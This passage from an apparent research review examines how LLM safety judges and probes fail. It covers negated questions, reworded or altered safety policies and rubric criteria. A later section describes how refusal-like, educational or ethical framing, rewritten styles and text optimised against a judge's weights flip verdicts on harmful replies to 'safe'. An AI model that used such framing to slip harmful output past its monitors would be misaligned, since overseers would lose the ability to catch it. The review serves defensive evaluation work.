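Cases where the judge switched its word give better evidence. Qwen2.5-14B gave consistent verdicts on 79% of the TriviaQA items, so it changed its word on most of them. The probe trained on its verdicts scored 0.085 at predicting the ordinary verdict from the negated state before the repair, and 0.933 after it. The isolated judgment works whether or not the word changes, so it must reflect something other than the word the judge is about to give.

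To test whether the judge uses that signal, Jang and colleagues pushed activations along the plain probe's direction, three quarters of the way through the network. The verdict margin moved as predicted. Going from the strongest push in one direction to the strongest in the other raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points, while random directions had almost no effect. The push also worked when the judge had to answer with letters, including the reversed code in which B meant correct, so it wasn't just a push towards "Yes". But about half of the plain direction's squared length lies in the expression subspace at the final layer, and they didn't repeat the test with the isolated direction. They claim that two parts of the representation are separate and leave open how the judge computes either part.

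### Late layers

The plain probe breaks down only in the later part of the network. Jang and colleagues fitted it at five depths on the correctness task:

| Depth | Ordinary question | Negated question | Negated, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 75% | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
| 90% | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| Final layer | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

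Halfway through the judge's layers, the probe works equally well under both questions. Fitted there, it scores 0.783 on negated questions without requiring $E$, only 0.019 less than the isolated judgment at the final layer. To check whether the instruction had reached the final token by that depth, Jang and colleagues ran a control that put the response format before the question. A probe could then identify the instruction with an AUROC of 0.99 before the judge wrote anything. They conclude that information about the instruction is available early but starts to interfere late.

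Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also trace errors to late layers, in a different task, in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They gave six open models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", and compared the logits of a right and a wrong ending. The right ending had the higher logit in 92–97% of ordinary sentences but only 45–58% of negated ones, which is about chance. Yet in 95–98% of the pairs of ordinary and negated sentences, adding the negation moved the difference between the two logits in the right direction.

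Zhou and colleagues then stopped late attention layers from bringing in information from most earlier tokens. Accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69%, which shows that those layers were causing some of the errors. They report results for the best starting layer in each model, which slightly overstates the gain, and the modified models still did far worse on negated sentences than on ordinary ones. Their measure of sensitivity is also lenient, since it counts a margin that moves from −5 to −4.9 as a correct response to the negation even though the model still strongly favors the wrong ending. The study supports the idea that late layers can override earlier processing, but it is weaker evidence than Jang and colleagues' results that the earlier processing had produced a correct answer.

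Researchers do not yet agree on how models process "not". Zhou and colleagues find that the middle layers mostly build a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid", and suppress the original idea to a lesser extent. Yoon and colleagues attribute more to suppression. In Gemma 3 12B, they found a direction that negation adds to the final token in the middle layers, and subtracting it restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. On their account, a model repeats "Madrid" when the suppression is too weak to overcome an answer it strongly supports, which would explain why confident answers are more likely to survive negation.

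Jang and colleagues tested only two-way judgments in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their judges answered in a word or a short sentence without reasoning first. They negated the correctness question with a prefix ("incorrect"), whereas many prompts would use "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests the two forms separately because a model may handle one better than the other.

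### Negation inside the statement

Earlier research on truth directions met a related problem, with the negation in the statement being assessed instead of in the question. According to Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that two directions are needed. One, $t_G$, separates true from false whatever the wording. The other, $t_P$, does so for affirmative statements and gives the reverse for negated ones. With $\tau = \pm1$ for true or false and $p = \pm1$ for affirmative or negated, this amounts to

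$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P .$$

A probe trained only on affirmative statements, where $p$ is always 1, learns the sum $t_G + t_P$. If the two directions are perpendicular, its score on a negated statement is $\tau(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2)$ plus a constant. The calculation is the same as for the safe and unsafe answers, with $t_P$ in place of the word to be written.

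In the statements about cities that Poulis and colleagues used, the product $\tau p$ is 1 if the city is in the named country and −1 if it isn't, whether or not the statement contains "not". For example, it is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for the same two statements about Australia. So $t_P$ may register only whether the city and the country belong together. That would be the same kind of association that Cheang and colleagues suspect is behind many apparent signals of truth.

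Poulis and colleagues tracked the two directions across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and after that $t_G$ dominated. A probe trained on affirmative statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4, but up to layer 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it reversed true and false. In the middle layers it worked on both kinds. The two-direction picture therefore describes only one stage of the model's computation.

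Together with Jang and colleagues' results, this suggests that a probe can go wrong in early layers, where the model may not yet have applied a "not" in the text it is assessing, and in late layers, where the word the model is about to write interferes with the probe. The middle layers look safest, at least in models of this size.

Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it changed the probe's direction so much that, for simple facts, the old and new directions were almost perpendicular. The question without "Answer:" barely changed the direction. Probes trained on bare statements may therefore not work on a judge that is about to give a verdict. Probes trained on simple facts failed when the model had to count, for example how many of five cities are in Germany. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) did find truth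 directions that stay consistent under logical changes such as negation, but only in the more capable of the models it tested.

For harmful content, the closest study is Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They applied contrast-consistent search to matched pairs of harmful and safe statements, for example a claim that women are too emotional to lead and one that women lead well in many fields. In other pairs, the two statements differed only by a "not". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and let the probe score all four texts. Their contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

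$$\text{CI} = p(\text{safe, Yes})\,p(\text{harmful, Yes}) + p(\text{safe, No})\,p(\text{harmful, No}).$$

If the probe assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and "No" gets the remainder, the index is $0.129 + 0.069 = 0.20$. If the "Yes" probabilities are instead 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77.

Across 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the larger models' layers, compared with 1.6% of the layers of models below 2 billion. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, while switching between negated and reworded pairs changed it by only 0.07. The probe couldn't have succeeded just by spotting the word "not", because similar shares of harmful and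 safe statements contained it (53% and 48%). The larger models' activations therefore reflect how "not" changes a harmful claim. Sadiekh and colleagues didn't ask the models for verdicts on the same statements, so we don't know whether the verdicts would have separated harmful from safe statements as well as the probe did.

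## Judges that misread a written rubric

Negating a question changes one word of a judge's instructions, but most safety judges also get a written policy or rubric, which may run to many clauses. A judge that interprets an answer correctly can still give the wrong verdict because it misreads or ignores the policy.

### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

A safety judge should reach the same verdict under two policies that mean the same thing. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave five judges a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked them to judge each record safe or unsafe. Four were small commercial models, which developers favour when there are many records to check, and the fifth was GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model.

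Judges sometimes change a verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed, even with randomness turned down to zero. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and measured how often two identical runs disagreed. The excess flip rate is the share of verdicts that change under a rewrite $T$, minus this noise:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T) = P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{jitter}}.$$

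GPT-5.4-mini changed about 9.5% of its verdicts under one rewrite, but identical runs disagreed 6.8% of the time, so the excess was only about 2.7 percentage points.

Three kinds of rewrite were meant to preserve the policy's meaning. One clause of the policy might read "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The first rewrite changes the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive voice. The second substitutes synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third puts exceptions first, so the clause would allow sharing with verified authorization and then forbid all other sharing.

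Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: how strong the duty is, what it covers, which exceptions apply, who has to prove what, what the default decision is, and how much risk counts as a violation. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and a model rewrote the rest until they passed too. This procedure is strict, but it may have missed some changes in meaning. One published synonym rewrite replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent", but a manager can authorize the release of someone's data without that person's consent.

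The table gives noise and excess flip rates in percent. The last column, which includes noise, shows how many verdicts changed when Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

| Judge | Rerun noise | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
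| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Weng and colleagues emphasize that moving the rubric's exceptions changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond noise. Changing only the sentence structure had a larger effect on Gemini 3 Flash, at 10.4%. GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts changed no more than noise would explain.

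The lenient policy covered the same risks as the strict one but set a higher threshold, for example "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation". Switching to it changed 32–71% of verdicts. Of the 516 changes across the five judges, all but one went from unsafe to safe, so the judges do respond to the policy's content. Each judge changed at least three times as many verdicts under this change as under any of the meaningless ones, so Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond to real and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

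A judge can change a verdict in the right direction when it should not have changed it at all. People labelled each record twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one, and Weng and colleagues chose their main sample so that the two labels differed for half of the records. If the 200 records in this test had the same balance, the labels differed for only 100 of them, but DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141 of its verdicts (70.5%). At least 41 of those changes would then be on records where the two labels agreed.

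Weng and colleagues also report that 18–43% of the four small judges' flips were unreasonable, meaning that the verdict on a clear case changed after a rewrite that preserved the meaning. Some of these flips would have happened anyway on a rerun. Of the five kinds of rewrite, the three described above preserve the meaning and the other two shift it slightly. Half of the records were clear cases, so if flips fell at random, about $\tfrac{3}{5}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 30\%$ would count as unreasonable. GPT-5.6-sol's share was 31%, which may be ordinary noise. Weng and colleagues treat the 18–43% as an upper bound because rewrites that move an exception might make it more prominent. Without those rewrites, the range is 15–34%.

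The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is better evidence. It was statistically significant for all four small judges, ranging from 2.7% to 6.5%. The judges mostly changed their verdicts on different records, which suggests that the cause lies more in the individual judge than in particular cases. The ranking of the judges also changed when Weng and colleagues repeated the test with another policy.

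None of this shows which of two conflicting verdicts is right. In one example, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy, but called it safe, which looks correct, once the policy's exceptions were moved to the front.

### Judges that keep to their own idea of safety

A judge could pass every rewording test by ignoring the policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, looked for this in 13 judges, three of them trained specially for safety. They describe judging as two steps. The judge first works out what a text contains, $h(x)$, meaning the type of risk and its severity. It then applies the policy $s$ to get a verdict:

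$$\hat y = g\big(h(x),\, s\big).$$

Removing the definition of safety from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02. The definition resembled those of the large AI companies, so the judges could do just as well without it by applying the standard they had learned in training. High accuracy under an ordinary policy is therefore poor evidence that a judge is following the policy.

Alloula and colleagues then changed the definition of what was safe. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a risky subject as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. To follow the new definitions, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts on a set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They changed about 5% on average, and accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

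Most of the judges could follow unusual instructions. They classified everything correctly under an absurd policy that made only ball sports unsafe. The others made errors on requests that are dangerous by ordinary standards but safe under that policy. Claude models and a small multilingual model called Tiny Aya got 15–45% of these wrong, and two of the specialized safety judges, Llama Guard and Nemotron, also did poorly. Llama Guard's result is notable because Inan and colleagues had trained the original version to consider only the categories in its prompt.

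In the most informative test, Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but removed every mention of safety and asked the judges to sort prompts into "class 1" and "class 2". The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", though still fewer than they should have. They could evidently recognise the content and apply much of the new rule, so many of the original errors must have come from the second step. The judges appear to associate "safe" and "unsafe" with a standard from training, much as Mishra and colleagues found for familiar labels with swapped definitions.

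A probe trained on labels from the new policy might well beat the judge's verdict here. But renaming the two answers also recovers part of the difference, without labels or access to activations, so the difference alone would not show that the judge has hidden knowledge.

Weng and colleagues, by contrast, saw large changes under a lenient policy, but two differences between the studies may explain this. A lenient policy moves the threshold for everything at once, while Alloula and colleagues reversed the treatment of particular subjects. Weng and colleagues' sample also contained far more borderline cases than usual, and borderline verdicts are easier to change. A judge may be able to become more lenient in general and still refuse to treat a mention of self-harm as safe.

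Alloula and colleagues also tested whether judges use extra information about the text itself. For English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06. For the multilingual prompts, explanations of local terms didn't consistently help, and judges kept the same verdict on over 70% of the prompts. A judge can be right to keep its verdict here, because the explanation doesn't change the correct label and the judge may already know the term. Judges changed their verdicts more often when a prompt contained rare words, which is consistent with their already knowing the more common terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

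### Three ways to misread a criterion

Many rubrics list separate criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Some criteria describe faults, so meeting them counts against the answer. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, includes such criteria. Legal experts wrote its 12,337 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. In one exam question, a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong door. The man who finds it thinks it is his, opens it, and later refuses to give back the flying disc inside. An answer can earn a total of 24 points on four criteria for explaining why this isn't fraud, and it loses 5 points on another if it calls his refusal fraud.

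A good answer doesn't call the refusal fraud, so the judge should mark the last criterion "not met". If the judge takes "met" to mean "good", it will mark the criterion as met and lower the score from 24 to 19. An answer that does call the refusal fraud would escape the deduction. The question "Is this answer incorrect?" can cause the same confusion, but here it affects only some of the lines in a long list.

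Chen and colleagues evidently expected this mistake. In their prompt, they explain fault criteria over several paragraphs, with examples, and say whether each criterion describes a fault. Their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with legal experts on 79% of criteria, but Chen and colleagues don't give a separate figure for fault criteria, so it's unclear how often judges make this mistake.

Judges also overlook requirements or invent them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had 18 models check individual criteria against research reports and long records of coding agents at work. In one example, an agent had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused, explaining that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. Under the criterion, the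 agent had to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge overlooked this requirement and passed the agent because it had kept the key secret.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and add requirements. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory or applied conditions that the situation hadn't triggered. It was still the best judge on these records, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) of 89.4%, close to the human annotators' 90.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook missing steps. The three models' errors on the coding records overlapped by only about a fifth, which suggests that the criteria themselves weren't misleading.

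Instructions about strictness can help or hurt. On a subset of the coding records, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Accuracy can also depend on how the judge works through the rubric. In *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 63.4% when it checked a whole list of criteria at once without reasoning, and 82.2% when it reasoned first and judged each criterion separately.

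A third mistake is to apply a criterion literally when doing so defeats its purpose. The most likely example is in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), in which two judges rated the fluency of news summaries from 1 to 5. The rubric reserved the top score for summaries with no capitalization or formatting problems. But the summaries, from the SummEval dataset, are all in lower case with odd spaces before the punctuation, so none of them could earn a 5 under a literal reading.

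The experts who rated the same summaries evidently didn't read the criterion that way, since their median score was 5 for 86% of them. The criterion is about errors "that make the text difficult to read", and a missing capital letter rarely does that. Gemma 3 matched the experts' score for only 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 for 25%, and both usually scored lower.

Haldar and colleagues say their rubric may have contributed to this, but they can't tell how much because they never varied its wording. If the rubric was the cause, the judges followed their instructions more closely than the experts did. A simple test would be to restore the capitals in the summaries or delete the words about capitalization from the rubric.

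### Inside two judges of news summaries

Haldar and colleagues also recorded the judges' activations, so theirs is the most direct comparison of a rubric score with a probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram had found no advantage for probes in rubric scoring, but their judges' scores were unrelated to human scores.

The data consist of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 older systems for the same 100 articles. Three experts rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency, and relevance. The two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each have about 27 billion parameters. They scored one criterion at a time, without reasoning first. Each score was the average of the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gave each number and rounded to a whole number.

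The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt at layer 53, out of 62 layers in Gemma and 64 in Qwen. Some probes took the whole activation vector as input, and others took the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the vector into a much longer list of numbers. These numbers, called features, are nearly all zero for any one text. A feature is more likely than a number in the original vector to represent a single recognizable thing. Gemma's autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 45 were nonzero on a typical prompt.

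For each criterion, Haldar and colleagues kept the features that were active unusually often on summaries that experts rated high or on summaries that they rated low. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion. When they shuffled the expert ratings, only about 2 to 6 features passed the same test, so chance explains few of the selections. They then trained probes on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' median rating and tested them on the other 320.

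They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between two sets of scores and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the scores were matched at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. A negative value doesn't mean that the judge ranks the summaries backwards. Suppose the experts give four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 3 and 2. The judge has ranked them perfectly, but α is −0.47 because every score is two points too low. Adding 2 to each score would raise α to 1.

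Haldar and colleagues also trained a model to predict the expert ratings from only the judge's five output probabilities, so that the judge's output and the probes were fitted to the same labels. The table shows α for this refitted output, the judges' own scores, and the probes.

| Judge and criterion | Judge's score | Refitted output | Probe, all activations | Probe, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
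| Gemma, coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.679 | 0.681 |
| Gemma, consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| Gemma, fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.581 | 0.558 |
| Gemma, relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.517 | 0.538 |
| Qwen, coherence | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Qwen, consistency | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.615 | 0.694 |
| Qwen, fluency | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.587 | 0.600 |
| Qwen, relevance | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.578 | 0.592 |

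Gemma's own fluency scores have an agreement of −0.419 with the experts, while a probe on its activations reaches 0.581, a gap of 1. Refitting the output alone, with the same labels the probe gets, raises its agreement to 0.380 and closes four fifths of that gap. Most of the information was therefore already in the judge's output, but its scores were in the wrong part of the scale, as one would expect from a judge that marks every summary down for its missing capitals.

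The remaining difference of about 0.2 is harder to dismiss, and Qwen shows a similar one. Gemma's result for coherence is perhaps stronger evidence, because its scores were reasonable, refitting them hardly helped, and the probes still did better by about 0.17. On relevance, the probes' lead over both judges' own scores is small enough to be due to chance.

Gemma's own score beats every probe on consistency, even though the probes had 1,280 labelled examples. Its margin over the probe on selected features is 0.082. Gemma has nine more layers after the one the probes read, and these can bring in more information from the article and combine it in ways a linear probe can't. A probe's accuracy is therefore only a lower limit on what a model represents. It's also possible that Gemma understood this criterion as the experts did, so the labels had little to add.

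In another control, a probe on 13 surface features of the text, including capitalization, length and punctuation, reached an α of at most 0.138. But the test summaries weren't fully new. Haldar and colleagues split the summaries without grouping them by article. Each article has 16 summaries, so nearly every test article also appears in the training data, and the same 16 systems wrote the summaries in both sets.

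The article being summarised explains almost none of the variation in expert ratings, but the system that wrote the summary explains up to 31%, depending on the criterion. Where it explains 31%, guessing each summary's rating from its system's average would give a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.31} \approx 0.56$. A probe could therefore look quite good just by recognising each system's style.

Haldar and colleagues reply that such a probe would do equally well on all four criteria, but they found that features chosen for one criterion predicted that criterion better than features pooled from all four. Their reply holds only if a system that does well on one criterion does well on the others. A system can write fluently and still get its facts wrong, and a probe could learn both tendencies. Testing the probe on systems absent from its training data would settle the question.

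The features reveal little about how the judges assess a summary. Most of Gemma's 140 selected features have automatically written descriptions. The largest identifiable group concerns numbers, and a few descriptions mention rating scales. This is expected because the judge is about to write a score at this token, and the probes may partly be detecting that score.

In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, more of the features signaled a bad summary than a good one. One reason may be that three of the four criteria specify which errors to penalize. Another possible reason is that bad summaries were rare for most criteria, which lets a feature single them out more sharply.

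The features depend on which criterion the judge is applying. When Haldar and colleagues selected features for the same criterion from two halves of the training data, the two sets overlapped by 86% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen. For different criteria, the overlap fell to 62% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen. The rubric therefore seems to affect what can be read from the activations, though this test compares quite different criteria rather than two wordings of the same one. Haldar and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether the scores changed, so they don't claim that the judges use these features.

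### A probe has a standard of its own

Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes reflect the experts' standard. The experts didn't mind lower case, but a probe trained on the same activations with a strict copy editor's ratings would have learned to deduct points for it. The fluency probe's success therefore can't show that Gemma internally judged the summaries to be fluent.

Being tied to one standard seriously limits a probe in safety work, where policies differ between products and change over time. Suppose a new policy reverses the correct label for 15 answers out of 100. A probe that was perfect under the old policy, and whose output stays the same, now labels 85 correctly. A judge that was also perfect under the old policy, and correctly changes only 5 of its verdicts, labels 90 correctly, so it beats the probe despite missing most of the changes.

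A new policy might change the probe's output, because it changes the activations the probe reads, which come from a token after the policy. If the judge's internal assessment follows the policy more closely than its verdict does, a probe might detect this. But new wording could also disturb the probe for no good reason, as the negated question did in Jang and colleagues' experiments.

A probe could tell these apart only if it passed both tests that Weng and colleagues applied to verdicts. Its output should stay the same when only the policy's wording changes, and change in the right places when the policy's meaning changes. The first test isn't enough alone because a probe that ignores the policy would pass it.

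None of these studies has probed a safety judge under reworded policies. Weng et al. and Alloula et al. tested verdicts. Haldar et al. looked at activations, but used fixed rubrics and news summaries. Jang et al. changed the question and the answer format, but not the policy.

Some of the data for such a test already exist. ASSEBench, one of the datasets that Weng and colleagues used, has strict and lenient human labels for 1,476 records of agents' behaviour. A researcher could run a judge on every record under both policies and train one probe on all the results. Where the two labels differ, the probe can match both only if it uses information about the policy, because the record is the same. But the labels differ for only about 10% of the records, so a probe that ignored the policy could still score about 95% overall. The comparison between the probe and the judge's verdicts would therefore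 have to use only the records where the labels differ.

Another approach is to train probes only to identify features of the content, such as the type of risk and its severity, and to apply the policy with ordinary software. Changing the policy would then require no new labels, as long as the categories stayed the same. This would avoid the judge's fixed definition of "unsafe". But because software would apply the policy, the probes could show only whether the judge had detected a danger, not whether it had worked out what the policy requires.

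## Safety judges misled by text around harmful content

A judge can understand its policy and still give the wrong verdict because of text around the content it is assessing. Adding a few reassuring sentences to a harmful answer doesn't make it harmless, so a judge that changes its verdict to "safe" in response is wrong. Researchers have tested judges by adding framing around an answer, changing its style, and using text optimised against a particular judge. Most of these studies recorded only verdicts, but some of the results still help show whether judges have hidden knowledge, because a judge that can be manipulated under one prompt may resist the same manipulation under another.

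### The same replies with text added

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks on language models. Half complied with a harmful request and half refused. Without changing the replies, the researchers added one of nine fixed pieces of text before or after each. Six were designed to make harmful replies look safe, and three to make refusals look dangerous. Some contained only commentary, while others made a new claim, for example about the purpose of the text.

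Zhou and colleagues tested eight judges, including two guard models and a simple keyword filter. Two of the judges were GPT-4o-mini with different grading prompts. A judge's flip rate is the share of its correct verdicts that changed when text was added. To measure noise, they had judges score identical text three times and counted how often the verdicts disagreed. The table gives percentages for three of the additions to harmful replies and leaves out the keyword filter.

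| Judge | Rerun noise | Refusal-like framing | Educational framing | Ethical commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, first prompt | 0.5 | 19.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter prompt | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

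With its first prompt, GPT-4o-mini correctly called 291 of the 300 harmful replies unsafe. Adding framing that resembled a refusal changed 58 of those verdicts (19.9%) to "safe". The same framing changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, which is less than its noise. Llama Guard 4 was most vulnerable to educational framing, which changed 12.3% of its verdicts. No addition changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts from OpenAI's guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is also less than its noise.

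GPT-4o-mini also became less consistent with the refusal-like framing. Across three runs, its verdicts disagreed on 10.0% of replies, compared with 0.5% without the framing. This suggests that the framing left some of its verdict margins close to zero. Most of the errors recurred across runs, though, so taking the majority verdict only reduced the flip rate to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4's verdicts hardly varied between runs, and under educational framing, 11.9% of them flipped in all three.

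Some added text made judges more accurate. A disclaimer led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch ten harmful replies it had missed, without making it miss any it had caught. Errors caused by added text also varied by subject. The refusal-like framing changed 46% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 verdicts on malware and hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the framing blends in better with prose than with code.

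One of the researchers checked 100 flips by hand, and a second annotator relabelled part of the sample. They confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge. The benchmark had wrongly labelled the other ten as refusals, though they contained harmful content. The replies come from four models that are now several generations old, and about 60% of the replies stop mid-sentence.

### A stricter prompt for the same model

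The two rows for GPT-4o-mini matter most for the question of hidden knowledge. With the stricter prompt, the refusal-like framing changed only 1.7% of the model's correct verdicts (five replies). The model, the replies and the framing were the same in both rows, so the improvement must have come from the prompt.

The first prompt already told the judge to assess content instead of tone, and warned that a reply can begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. The stricter prompt was shorter, and told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, actionable harmful content. It also put this instruction before the reply, while the first prompt put its warning after. These models process each word using only the text before it, so an instruction must come first to affect how the model processes the reply itself. Zhou and colleagues changed the wording, length and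 placement all at once, so their results can't show which difference mattered.

The published flip rates imply that GPT-4o-mini correctly judged about 260 of the 300 unaltered refusals safe under either prompt, which suggests that it didn't resist the framing by calling almost everything unsafe. With the stricter prompt, it usually called real refusals safe and harmful replies with refusal-like framing unsafe, so changing the prompt was enough to show that the model could tell them apart.

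A stricter prompt closes most of the gap of about 20 percentage points between GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and full recognition of the 291 harmful replies, without labels or access to activations. If a probe fitted under the first prompt had recognised all 291 despite the framing, that gap would have looked like strong evidence of hidden knowledge. The stricter prompt shows that the model could recognise the harm, but not that it did so when it answered the first prompt. Testing that would require examining the model's internals during the mistaken verdict, for example with a probe.

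### Changed style and optimised text

Style can mislead a judge even when nobody intends it to. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in several styles. People who labelled the new versions almost always agreed with the original labels. The classifier for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, is a model trained to judge whether an answer complies. It missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original style and 36% in a narrative style. Llama Guard 3 missed 4% of the originals and 2% of the narrative versions, a difference of one answer.

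Harmless text around the answers had a larger effect. WildGuard, a guard model that had missed 2% of the harmful answers, now labelled every answer safe, whether harmful or harmless. It may have lost the information that separated the two, or its verdict margins may still have ranked harmful answers above harmless ones while all falling below the threshold. Eiras and colleagues report only verdicts, so their results can't show which happened.

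*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models that received a short grading prompt. Each judged 596 human-labelled replies. At least one of four kinds of framing changed 57% to 100% of the three models' correct "unsafe" verdicts, but only 3.4% of the classifier's. However, text that Gao optimised using the classifier's weights changed 21 of 30 of its confident and correct verdicts.

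The 100% figure comes from a judge that had recognised only 16 of about 270 harmful replies, and framing reversed all 16 verdicts. A judge that so rarely answers "unsafe" may do so only by a small margin, in which case almost any added text could change its verdict. Gao didn't tune the prompts, and the results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that tuning may matter a great deal. Two people checked 80 replies from the study whose verdicts had flipped, and all 80 still contained the harmful content. In two cases, the refusal-like framing had at first misled one of the checkers too.

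Guards also do worse on attacks they haven't seen before. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects the public prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder. A probe trained on public benchmarks could have the same weakness.

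### Replies from models under attack

Attacks on the answering model can make a judge's work harder even when they don't target the judge, because they often produce strange or garbled text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four models under five kinds of attack, including asking many times. On a balanced subset, the four judges they tested agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance, on average.

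For one judge, JailJudge, AUROC on replies from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Its scores barely ranked harmful replies above harmless ones, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain the errors. The judges also tended to fail on the same replies, so combining their verdicts helped little.

These figures look worse than they would in ordinary use because of how the researchers chose the replies. People labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept harmless replies that had misled that judge. The labels also counted a reply as harmful if the model had tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with those labels without misreading the reply.

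Still, fitting a probe here would be informative. If a judge's score ranks replies almost at random and a probe on the same judge ranks them well on new attacks, calibration can't explain the difference. Schwinn and colleagues didn't run this test.

### Current frontier judges

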